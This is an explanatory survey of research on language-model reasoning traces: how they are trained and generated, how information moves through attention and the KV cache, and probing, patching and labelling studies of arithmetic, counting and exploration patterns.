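# The structure of reasoning traces in language models and how information moves through them

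## How a reasoning trace is produced and how information can move along it

A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. A trace may contain a plan, calculations, checks and abandoned attempts. Traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Reasoning models*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation. The text resembles a person's rough working, but researchers disagree about what it is and how much of the model's computation depends on the written words.

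Researchers study how the text of a trace is organised and how information from an early step reaches a later one. In most of this work, a step is a sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences because they are more coherent than single tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the intermediate results of tasks such as long addition into a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. Later, chain-of-thought prompting produced similar text from models without this training, using a few worked examples or the instruction to think step by step.

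Reasoning models learn to produce traces through training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one recipe in detail. For each question, the model writes 16 outputs, which are scored by simple rules. One rule rewards a correct final answer, and another rewards placing the reasoning between two markers. The training program subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each output's score and divides the result by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all have the right format, each correct output gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes outputs with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

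These rewards do not grade the reasoning itself. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* that such training also typically spreads credit evenly over all the tokens of an output, so it does not single out the steps that mattered. This recipe produced an experimental model, R1-Zero. The main model, R1, first learned from thousands of examples written in a conversational style, and was also rewarded for keeping to one language. Some of the order in its traces may therefore be a style it learned from those examples.

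### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model produces one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Because the draw is random, one question can lead to many different traces. A rollout is a continuation that the model writes from a given point.

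Each run of the model is called a forward pass. In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token passes through a stack of layers. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48. A token enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. A token's numbers at a given layer are called its activations. The last token's activations at the top layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

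In each layer, attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, point out that attention is the only operation that mixes information across positions, so anything that passes from one token to another inside the model must go through attention.

Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head turns each token's activations into three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each of those tokens' values by its weight and adds up the results. Later tokens get a weight of zero, so information only moves forward through the text.

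The attention weights of one head for a whole text form a square table called the attention matrix. Each row shows how one token divides its attention over the text so far as it draws in information, and the weights in the row sum to 1. Each column shows how much weight each later token gives to one token. Columns have no fixed sum, and a high column average means that much of the later text draws on that token.

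### Two routes from an early step to a later one

The software keeps the keys and values of past tokens at each layer in the KV cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains. This lets the model generate each new token without reprocessing the whole text. An early step can thus affect a later one through its words or through these stored keys and values. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) call the first route the token feedback channel and the second the attention channel.

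Each written token can carry only a little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100,000. The token also doesn't show whether another continuation was almost equally probable. But it enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer, so every layer can use it.

The stored states hold far more, since each token leaves behind long vectors at every layer, but information in them can only move up through the layers. An activation at layer 20 can influence later tokens at layer 21 and above, but never at layer 5. When a result first appears in a late layer, the lower layers of later tokens can't use it until the model writes it down. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that in a single pass through a model with L layers, information can move from one position to another at most L times. Writing T tokens takes T passes, and the tokens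 link each pass to the next.

The stored state of a word can also contain more than the word. The model computes it from all the preceding text, so the state of a "4" may record what the 4 is counting. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a short summary after each block of its trace and then continue without access to the block. Normally the cache keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it still had access to the block. To separate the effect of the words from that of the stored states, the researchers added a second condition in which they kept the summary's words but recomputed its keys and values without the block. Since the words are the same in both conditions, a difference in accuracy suggests that the stored states carry additional information.

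Some models depart from the standard design, such as Mistral 7B, where each layer can attend only to a window of recent tokens. Information can still travel beyond that window by moving to a later token at each layer. With L layers and a window of W tokens, it can travel at most L × (W − 1) tokens, or 20,440 tokens for 40 layers and a window of 512. DeLise and Cromelin stress that this limit describes possible dependence, and that the model may not use every available path. The same caution applies to full attention. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), other designs, including Mamba and the DeltaNet layers in Kimi K3, usually pass information along in a running internal state. In these designs, the cache of keys and values holds at most part of the information passed along.

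### A trace of four sentences

Suppose the question is what 12 pens cost at £2 for three, and a model writes this trace:

1. I will count the groups of three and multiply by the price of a group.
2. 12 / 3 = 4.
3. 4 × 2 = 8.
4. The answer is £8.

Sentence 2 depends on the plan in sentence 1 and two numbers in the question. Sentence 3 uses the 4 from sentence 2, the price from the question and the decision to multiply from the plan. Sentence 4 copies the 8 from sentence 3. A diagram of these dependencies has arrows from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. Sentences 1 and 2 lead to the answer only through sentence 3.

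An attention matrix for the same trace might look like the one below. The numbers are invented, each sentence counts as a single token, and the question is left out.

| Sentence drawing information in | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In the last row, sentence 4 draws mostly on sentence 3. In the first column, every later sentence gives some weight to the plan, 0.33 on average. Sentence 3 has a higher average, 0.70, but it is based on only one later sentence, and averages for the last steps of any real trace have the same problem. A large weight also does not establish a cause, because the head may bring in a value that makes no difference to the next token. For this reason, Bogdan and colleagues did not rely on attention weights alone.

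To measure a sentence's causal effect on the answer, we change the sentence and compare the answers. Suppose we replace sentence 2 with "12 / 3 = 5" and let the model continue. If the model uses the new result, sentence 3 becomes "5 × 2 = 10" and the answer rises from £8 to £10. The total effect, through all routes, is £2. To measure the direct effect, which doesn't pass through sentence 3, we make the same replacement but hold sentence 3 at "4 × 2 = 8". If the model copies the 8, the answer stays at £8 and the direct effect is zero. If one continuation in five instead went back to sentence 2 and gave £10, the direct effect on the average answer would be £0.40.

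These ideas come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines a controlled direct effect as the change in an outcome when one variable changes and the others stay at chosen values. A 2019 paper with the same main title also describes Pearl's natural indirect effect, in which only the variable between the cause and the outcome changes. In the pen example, we leave "12 / 3 = 4" in place and give sentence 3 the text it would have had after the error, "5 × 2 = 10". If the answer becomes £10, the indirect effect is £2, which equals the total effect.

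A sentence's measured effect also depends on whether a researcher looks at the later steps or the final answer. If sentence 1 had planned to find the price of one pen, sentence 2 would have divided £2 by 3 and sentence 3 would have multiplied the result by 12, but the answer would still have been £8.

Resampling measures total effects in a real trace. The model regenerates a step and everything after it many times, so the consequences of changing the step can build up. Bogdan and colleagues use attention suppression to estimate direct effects. They keep the text fixed, block later tokens from attending to one sentence, and record how the predictions for each later sentence change. This doesn't fully isolate direct effects, because the block also alters the stored states of the sentences in between, even though their wording stays the same.

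### Measuring a change in a distribution

A model that randomly answers either £8 or £10 has no single answer to compare, so researchers compare distributions of answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, researchers multiply each possible answer's probability under the first distribution by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the answer's probability under the second, then add up the results.

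Suppose that without a certain step the model gives £8 and £10 equally often, a distribution of (0.5, 0.5), and that with the step it gives £8 nine times in ten, or (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of the first from the second is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the step first, as here. Swapping the two distributions lowers the result to about 0.37 nats. The divergence does not measure whether a step helped, because it would also be 0.51 if the step had moved the model to £10 nine times in ten. If a rare answer turns up without the step but never in 100 rollouts with it, the formula divides by zero, and the researcher has to decide how to treat the empty count.

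### Ways of studying a trace

Researchers label the steps of a trace by what they do, such as planning, calculating or checking, often using another language model. They examine attention weights and activations as the model processes the trace. They resample by having the model continue many times from a chosen point and comparing where the continuations end. They also intervene by changing words, attention or activations and measuring the effects.

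Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a given fact from them. Kontonis and colleagues placed a random five-digit passcode in one block of a real trace and trained a probe to recover the digits from the stored states of later summaries. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right. No passcode appeared in both the training and the validation data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising. The team also tested a summary that came before the passcode and so could not contain information about it. Controls like these guard against mistaking patterns created by the probe for information in the activations, but they cannot show that the model uses that information. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

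Changing the words in a trace raises a different problem, because the model might never have written the new text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text, and off-policy if not. To get an on-policy expression of doubt after sentence 2 of the pen trace, a researcher samples many next sentences from the model and keeps one that expresses doubt. If the researcher wrote "Wait, that is wrong" and inserted it, the sentence would usually be off-policy, as would one taken from another model's trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a common form of insertion, in which researchers place a hint at the start of the trace and the model continues as if it had written the hint itself.

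Off-policy text lets a researcher test any change, including ones the model would almost never make, but the model may be reacting to the oddness of the insertion. On-policy text avoids this problem but takes many samples, and it cannot test a sentence that the model never produces. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use less computation by keeping one finished trace, deleting its steps one at a time and measuring how probable the remaining steps still are. Unlike resampling, this method describes only that trace and not the range of traces the model could have written.

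These methods require access that the providers of closed models mostly withhold. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, though users can get a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also offers summaries of its hosted models' reasoning. Outsiders cannot label sentences they cannot see, and they cannot read activations or block attention without the model's weights. Most studies therefore use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek released R1 and smaller models trained on its outputs, partly to help research into how long reasoning works. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss returns its raw trace, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Many of the models in these studies are small. Bogdan and colleagues worked mainly with a 14-billion-parameter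 model, and Wei and colleagues with four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot repeat these tests on the leading closed models to check whether their traces work the same way.

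## The case that written steps carry the computation

On one view, a model writes down intermediate results because later steps need them, as a person does when working out a long sum on paper. The model's fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute in a single forward pass, and writing results down gets around this limit by letting later passes build on them. The trace then serves as working memory, and the answer depends on what it contains.

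If the written steps carry the computation, an intermediate value should be absent from the model's activations when the model first processes the question and appear at about the step that states it. Changing that step should change the answer. Deleting the trace just before the model answers should ruin the answer, while deleting the question at that point should do little harm. Testing these predictions requires knowing every intermediate value and where it belongs. This is rarely possible with real traces, so the best evidence comes from artificial tasks such as counting and chains of small sums.

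### Iteration heads and parallel routes

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out in detail how a trace could serve as memory. They studied tasks that a program would solve with a loop, keeping a state s and updating it at each input x_t in turn by a fixed rule, s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t). In the parity task, which asks whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd, the state starts at 0 and flips at every 1. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 give the states 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final state of 1 means "odd".

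The researchers trained small Transformers, with two layers and one attention head in each, to write out all the states after the inputs. To write state t, the network needs input t and the previous state, which is the token it has just written. To find input t, the first head attends to the marker at the end of the inputs and copies its position. Subtracting this from the current position gives t, which the second head uses to attend to input t. The last part of the network then applies the rule F. The researchers called this arrangement an iteration head. They first derived it on paper, then found the same attention pattern in networks trained on sequences of up to 32 inputs.

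The two heads only fetch information, so the same heads should work for any rule. To test this, Cabannes and colleagues took a network trained to copy its inputs and retrained only the part that applies the rule. The network then solved parity with 100% accuracy. But the training data spelled out every state, so the networks had to learn to write them. The result shows that a trace can work as a memory, but larger models trained on ordinary text might use their traces differently.

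*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found a more complicated process in a larger model, Llama-2 7B. The study used questions about invented creatures so that the model could not rely on remembered facts. For example, the model was told that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and had to decide whether Max is bright. In the first 16 layers, attention heads mostly moved information between related creatures. The heads that wrote the answer were at or after the 16th layer, and they collected it from the worked examples in the prompt, the question and the trace at the same time. The model used its trace more for some kinds of step than for others.

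Researchers have since measured when each value appears in larger and newer models, and how the answer changes when the trace is missing. A survey of this work, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), describes multi-step reasoning as a mixture of step-by-step calculation, shortcuts that run in parallel, and occasional justification after the fact.

### When each value appears in multi-step arithmetic

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed how to lay out the trace. For this problem, the model copies both equations, works out that B is 5, copies the equation for A again, replaces B with 5 and arrives at 6. Every value was a single digit, and the models solved almost all the problems.

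To find out when a model has computed B, the researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others, with no sum appearing in both sets. They counted a value as computed at the first token where a probe in any layer was more than 90% accurate. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on a problem with three calculations, "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, A = ?".

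| Variable | Calculations needed | Best probe accuracy before the trace | Best accuracy during the trace | Equation in which accuracy passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% | C = 3 |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% | B = 5 |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% | A = 6 |

Probes could read each calculated value only in the equation that states it, starting a few tokens before the digit. Values that needed no calculation, such as B in a problem that contains "B = 2", were readable as soon as the model had processed the question. When a problem included a variable that did not affect the answer, probe accuracy for that variable never exceeded 44%. On the two-calculation problem, the timing was the same in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

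The figures for single calculations are less clear-cut. On the two-calculation problem, probes recovered B before the trace began in 29% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. The models therefore seem to do part of the first calculation while processing the question. A linear probe may also miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form.

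A readable value also does not necessarily control what the model does. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), an exploratory intervention greatly changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. An earlier attempt in the same study to push activations towards a chosen answer failed its own checks, so it supports no conclusion.

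Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to test for a causal role. They ran the model on one problem, stored its activations, and copied some of them into the same positions while the model worked on another problem. For example, the stored activations might come from "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4" (answer 7) and be copied into a run on "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" (answer 6). If the model then answers 7, the copied activations carried information that determines the answer. They copied the activations for one equation and four layers at a time, over 2,000 problems.

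In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the trace often changed the final answer, but patching the question had little effect. The same was true of intermediate values. When the model was about to write "B = 5", patching "B = 2 + 3" in the trace changed the digit, while patching the same equation in the question changed almost nothing. Patches worked only in the equation the model was writing or in the most recent one that stated a value or sum it needed. Some models outside the Qwen family also depended weakly on the question.

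Two features of the design favour the finding that the model relies on recent equations. The trace copies each equation from the question shortly before using it, because the worked examples did so, which makes the question itself largely redundant. The researchers also kept the rest of the text fixed, so a patch at "B = 2 + 3" could not affect the answer by changing the later "B = 5" to "B = 6". The finding therefore concerns direct effects, and an early step may still have a large total effect.

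### Counting with and without a trace

Two studies from September 2026 looked at counting, where the intermediate values are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Both used models that can answer directly or after writing a trace.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count the records of a certain kind in a long passage. When the models wrote no trace, their median accuracy over 12 comparisons in passages of about 1,000 tokens was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Writing a trace raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

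The team then examined how two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, handled passages of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answered directly, certain attention heads attended to most of the records at once. When they wrote a trace, they listed the records one by one, and just before each item certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. When the researchers switched off these next-record heads partway through a list, failures to produce the correct next item rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points for random heads in the same layers. The rate of wrong final counts rose by 100 points in both models, but switching off random heads also raised it, by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma, so some of that increase would follow from switching off almost any heads.

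Next, the researchers looked at how the models keep track of their place in the count. They averaged the activations for each position, from the first record to the tenth, and assigned new activations to the nearest average. This identified the correct position 98% of the time for items in Qwen's traces, but 46% of the time for records in the passage when the model answered directly. The running count thus takes a compact form in the trace, with little overlap between one number and the next. However, these traces numbered their items, so the activations may partly reflect the written numbers.

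A second test avoided this problem by using lists without numbers. Shan and colleagues copied the activations of one item onto the item before it, for example from the sixth item to the fifth. A model that relied on these activations to keep its place would then skip the sixth record and continue with the seventh. Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers copied an item's own activations back onto it, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so in two trials. After a skip, the models almost always continued correctly from the new place. But the copied activations contain the record as well as the count, so the models may have continued with whatever followed that record in the passage, without using a count.

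Finally, the team tested whether the answer comes from the passage's records or from the trace. They kept a finished trace fixed and set the activations of one or the other to zero just before the answer. Zeroing the records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while zeroing the trace cut it to 1% and 15%. By that stage the models no longer needed the records they had counted, as the working-memory view predicts.

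A trace also introduces a source of error, because missing a single record makes the count wrong. If each retrieval fails 1% of the time, the model finds all 20 records only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Consistent with this, accuracy with a trace still fell when the passage was long and the count was high.

The other study, *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026), gave seven models a sequence of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In a typical case, one appeared 22 times and the other 18. A perfect counter gives every letter the same weight. To see how far the models departed from this, the study used a regression to estimate how strongly a target letter at each position affected the answer.

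Direct answers depended heavily on the last few letters and were, on average, about as accurate as guesses. With a trace, the letters had nearly equal weight in the answer, and accuracy improved. In both conditions, attention from the answer to the original letters stayed concentrated on the first and last ones, so the improvement can't be explained by the models attending evenly to all the letters when they answered. In the traces that the researchers selected for close study, attention moved letter by letter as the model counted, and the answer then drew on the counts the model had written.

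This part of the evidence is descriptive. Xue and colleagues propose two interventions to test it but did not run either. One is to supply correct running counts along with the letters and compare the effect with that of uninformative text of the same length. The other is to change the counts in the trace, or disrupt attention to them, and measure the effect on the answer. They acknowledge that the models might already form a count while receiving the letters, and that the trace might only make it easier to use.

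### Moving single activations out of a trace

The arithmetic and counting tasks were built for these experiments. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, instead used GSM8K, a standard set of arithmetic word problems with 1,319 test questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer each question twice, once step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the activation of one token in the step-by-step trace, at one layer, to the end of the answer-only prompt, and the model continued from there.

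| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a trace | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy with a trace | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Questions that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The figure in the last row is higher than the accuracy of the traces themselves, so even traces that led to a wrong answer nearly always contained an activation from which the model could reach the right one. But the researchers tried many patches on each question and needed only one to succeed. A trace of 150 tokens, patched at 16 layers, gives 2,400 attempts. In most layers, between a fifth and a third of patches worked. When the team replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still produced the correct answer, so most of the effect came from the content of the activations.

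Mehrafarin and colleagues found that patches from verbs worked 42% of the time in Llama and 47% in Qwen, while patches from the results of calculations worked 19% and 12% of the time. Patches from the first quarter of a trace also worked more often than patches from the last quarter, at 34% against 22% in Llama. These findings fit poorly with a simple version of the working-memory view. If the written results held the solution, patches from them should work best, and patches from later tokens should work better than patches from earlier ones.

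The models' output after a patch helps to explain this. Many patches from verbs led Llama to write out a full solution, despite the instruction to give only an answer. Such solutions were correct in 62.5% of cases overall, compared with 10.8% when a patch led to a bare answer. An early activation seems to give the model an approach to the problem, which it then has to work through in writing. When the models could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, patches from the last quarter of the trace recovered the most answers, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer. The experiment therefore indirectly supports the view that written steps carry the computation, because the patched models mostly succeeded by writing the steps again.

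### From the trace to the answer in distilled R1 models

The models in the arithmetic studies wrote traces because they were prompted to. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, these models were about 10 percentage points more accurate with a trace than without one. The gain for the full R1 was about 5 points.

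While these models write the answer, certain heads in the middle layers attend heavily to the trace. In the examples the team examined, this attention usually started at the beginning of the trace and moved forward as the answer progressed, often stopping near a word such as "wait". In one failure, the smallest model stated without justification that "C is 0" and dropped the constant term of a polynomial. In one of these heads, attention from that statement went to an earlier remark that a different term was zero, while attention averaged over all heads went mostly to nearby words.

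For the causal test, the researchers used pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They copied, or "patched", the activation of one key token from the trace for one question into the trace for the other. They then measured how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the answer fully flips). The change reached about 0.5. In the middle layers, the effect of patching the trace faded and the effect of patching the last tokens before the answer grew, which suggests that information moves from the trace to those tokens in these layers.

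A shift of 0.5 is about halfway to the other answer, so this one token carries a good deal of the information but not all of it. The token is part of a phrase that states the trace's conclusion. A model that copied its conclusion into the answer would behave the same way, however it had reached that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the answer depends on the stated conclusion, but less evidence that the conclusion depends on the steps before it.

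### How far the evidence reaches

In the arithmetic and counting tasks, each problem has one obvious route to the answer, and the correct layout is either given or easy to guess. Long traces on open-ended problems contain false starts, repeated checks and changes of method. Shan and colleagues analyzed only list items they could identify automatically and left out passages of self-reflection, so their analysis misses much of what makes such traces different. Kudo and colleagues also limit their conclusion to controlled settings. They note that models may not need a trace when general knowledge is enough, citing an experiment in which a probe could predict answers to sports questions before the trace began. Difficulty may matter for the same reason, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that it shapes the causal role of the trace.

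It is also unclear whether the words themselves carry the computation. Most of the interventions above change activations, not the text. The activation stored at a "5" can hold much more than the digit, so these experiments locate the computation in the trace but don't separate the effect of the written text from that of the activations stored with it. *Opening the Black Box* describes models that could still solve complex tasks after generating only dots in place of reasoning. The dots contain no intermediate results, so the benefit presumably comes from the additional forward passes and the activations they store. Patching can also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, as can editing the text.

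Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, suggest instead that a trace helps by acting as a template that narrows down what the model is likely to write next. They found that outputs that followed the template more closely were more often correct. The 2025 version of the paper covers six models and nine datasets, a wider range than most of the work on arithmetic. But the finding is a correlation, and a model that calculates correctly may also be more likely to keep to the expected format. A template alone also would not explain why copying activations from another problem changes a particular digit.

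A trace can do harm even on problems with many steps. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained some models to write the proof before the verdict and others to give only the verdict. They trained the models on examples with proofs up to the median length and tested them on examples with longer proofs.

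Models that wrote proofs usually did better on sets with varied statements and fairly short proofs, while models that answered directly did better on sets with little variety. One of the less varied sets was based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. Proofs in that set can be extremely long, yet direct answers were ahead by as much as 50 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests that written steps don't always become more valuable as chains of reasoning get longer.

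The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the study for a wider audience, offers the explanation that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer. The paper itself derives this effect only for a much simpler task, in which a one-layer network decides whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. Doubling the network's width doubles the longest chain it can learn if it answers directly, but increases that length by a factor of only about 1.4 if it first writes out the chain. The language models' errors point to another cause. On the sets with long proofs, models that wrote out traces often failed to finish, even though they generally gave fewer wrong verdicts than models that answered directly.

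These results limit how often a trace is useful, but they leave open whether a model depends on the steps it does write, since a model that never completes its proof can still have used every line of it. The setup also differs from that of ordinary reasoning models, because Tong and colleagues trained their models to imitate formal proofs produced by a fixed search procedure, dead ends included, and every question had only two possible answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning can develop its own way of setting out a problem, which might be shorter.

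## The case that traces alternate between exploring and consolidating

The arithmetic and counting tasks had one obvious method, but traces on harder problems also contain guesses, abandoned attempts and repeated checks. According to a second view, these follow a pattern in which the model alternates between exploring and consolidating. It explores by raising possibilities it has not settled on, such as a new method, a guess or another reading of the question, and consolidates by working out, checking or building on one of them.

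Researchers have looked for this order at two scales. Over a whole trace, a model might move once from exploring to calculating to checking. Along the way, it might also go back and forth many times in short loops. Evidence for one scale is not evidence for the other, because a model could pass through the three stages without looping, or loop throughout without any overall direction.

### Episode theory and ThinkARM

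The labels in much of this work come from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 episode theory. Schoenfeld studied hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved unfamiliar mathematics problems, and divided the recordings into episodes, each serving a single function. Success depended both on mathematical knowledge and on how well people planned, monitored and evaluated their work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were the first to apply the theory to a reasoning model, in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*. They labelled by hand 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's traces on 38 questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. They also labelled whole paragraphs, because a model can plan or calculate in the middle of a longer stretch of checking.

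Several of the same researchers then built ThinkARM, a framework that labels traces automatically. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied it to 15 models' responses to 100 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, a total of 410,991 sentences. ThinkARM labels only sentences, using Schoenfeld's six original episodes, the later Monitor label, and a new label for answers.

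| Label | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| Read | Restates the question |
| Analyze | Recalls relevant theory or draws a firm inference |
| Plan | Announces the next step |
| Implement | Carries out a calculation or another planned step |
| Explore | Suggests an idea tentatively ("Maybe we can try...") |
| Verify | Judges whether a result or method is right |
| Monitor | Marks a pause or hesitation, without mathematical content ("Hmm", "Wait") |
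| Answer | States an answer to the problem |

GPT-5 assigned the labels using a detailed guidebook. To check its labels, the researchers hand-labelled all 7,067 sentences in the responses to nine of the problems. GPT-5's labels matched theirs 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83. GPT-5 correctly labelled 91% of the Explore sentences but only 72% of the Monitor sentences, and it labelled 12% of the Monitor sentences as Verify.

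The narrow definition of Explore probably matters more than these errors. Suppose a model writes "Maybe we can try small values of n" and then calculates for twenty sentences. Under the guidebook, only the first sentence counts as Explore and the calculations count as Implement, even if the model later abandons them. ThinkARM's Explore label therefore measures how often a model proposes possibilities, but misses most of the text in which the model pursues them.

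### How much models explore

Reasoning models divide their text quite differently from models that answer directly. The table gives the percentage of tokens under five of the labels and the average response length.

| Model | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Monitor | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 9,250 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 12,931 |
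| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 2,649 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.8 | 45.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 700 |

R1 writes about 850 tokens of exploration per problem, while Qwen2.5-32B writes about 6. All seven reasoning models with readable traces spent between 9% and 14% of their tokens exploring, compared with at most 2.6% for the standard models. The two rows for Qwen3-32B are the most informative because they compare one model with itself. Li and colleagues had only the final responses from closed reasoning models such as o3-mini, and these resembled the responses of standard models.

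A model can acquire this habit by imitation. The smallest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned from R1's outputs and spent 13% of its tokens exploring. Much of the pattern can also remain when traces are shortened. One efficiency training method cut this model's responses from 9,897 tokens to 5,312, while exploration fell from 13% to 9% and verification from 11% to 10%. L1, a harsher method, cut them to 2,437 tokens. Exploration rose to 15%, but verification fell to 7% and many loops between analysing and verifying disappeared. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), which trained a classifier on the ThinkARM labels, found that the shares changed very little under its own method of shortening traces.

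### The course of a whole trace

Li and colleagues found three phases in the traces of reasoning models. The model first sets up the problem by reading, analysing and planning, and most exploration also happens early. Calculation peaks in the middle. In the last phase, the model converges on an answer, verifying more and more before it states the result. Monitor sentences are most common near the beginning and the end. Li and colleagues call this pattern a "heartbeat", although the sequence of phases doesn't repeat as a heartbeat does.

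To draw these curves, they divided every trace into 25 equal parts, calculated the fraction of each label's tokens that fell in each part, and compared the timing across traces. Each label therefore has its own scale. If a trace has 100 Explore tokens and 1,000 Implement tokens, and 8% of each fall in the tenth part, both curves have the same height there, even though that part has ten times as many Implement tokens. The curves show when a label tends to occur, but not which label is most common in a given part of the trace.

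A more serious problem is that averaging traces can produce a gradual trend that no single trace has. If four traces each switch abruptly from exploring to calculating, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, the average share of exploration falls gradually from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and then zero. Averaging can also hide alternation. If every trace alternates strictly between the two activities but switches at different times, the average is nearly flat.

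Li and colleagues checked whether the heartbeat comes from mixing different kinds of problem. They compared seven fields of mathematics, including algebra, geometry and number theory, and found that each label's share was broadly similar across them. But these shares don't show when each label occurs in a trace, and averaging the traces within one field could still produce smooth phases that no single trace follows.

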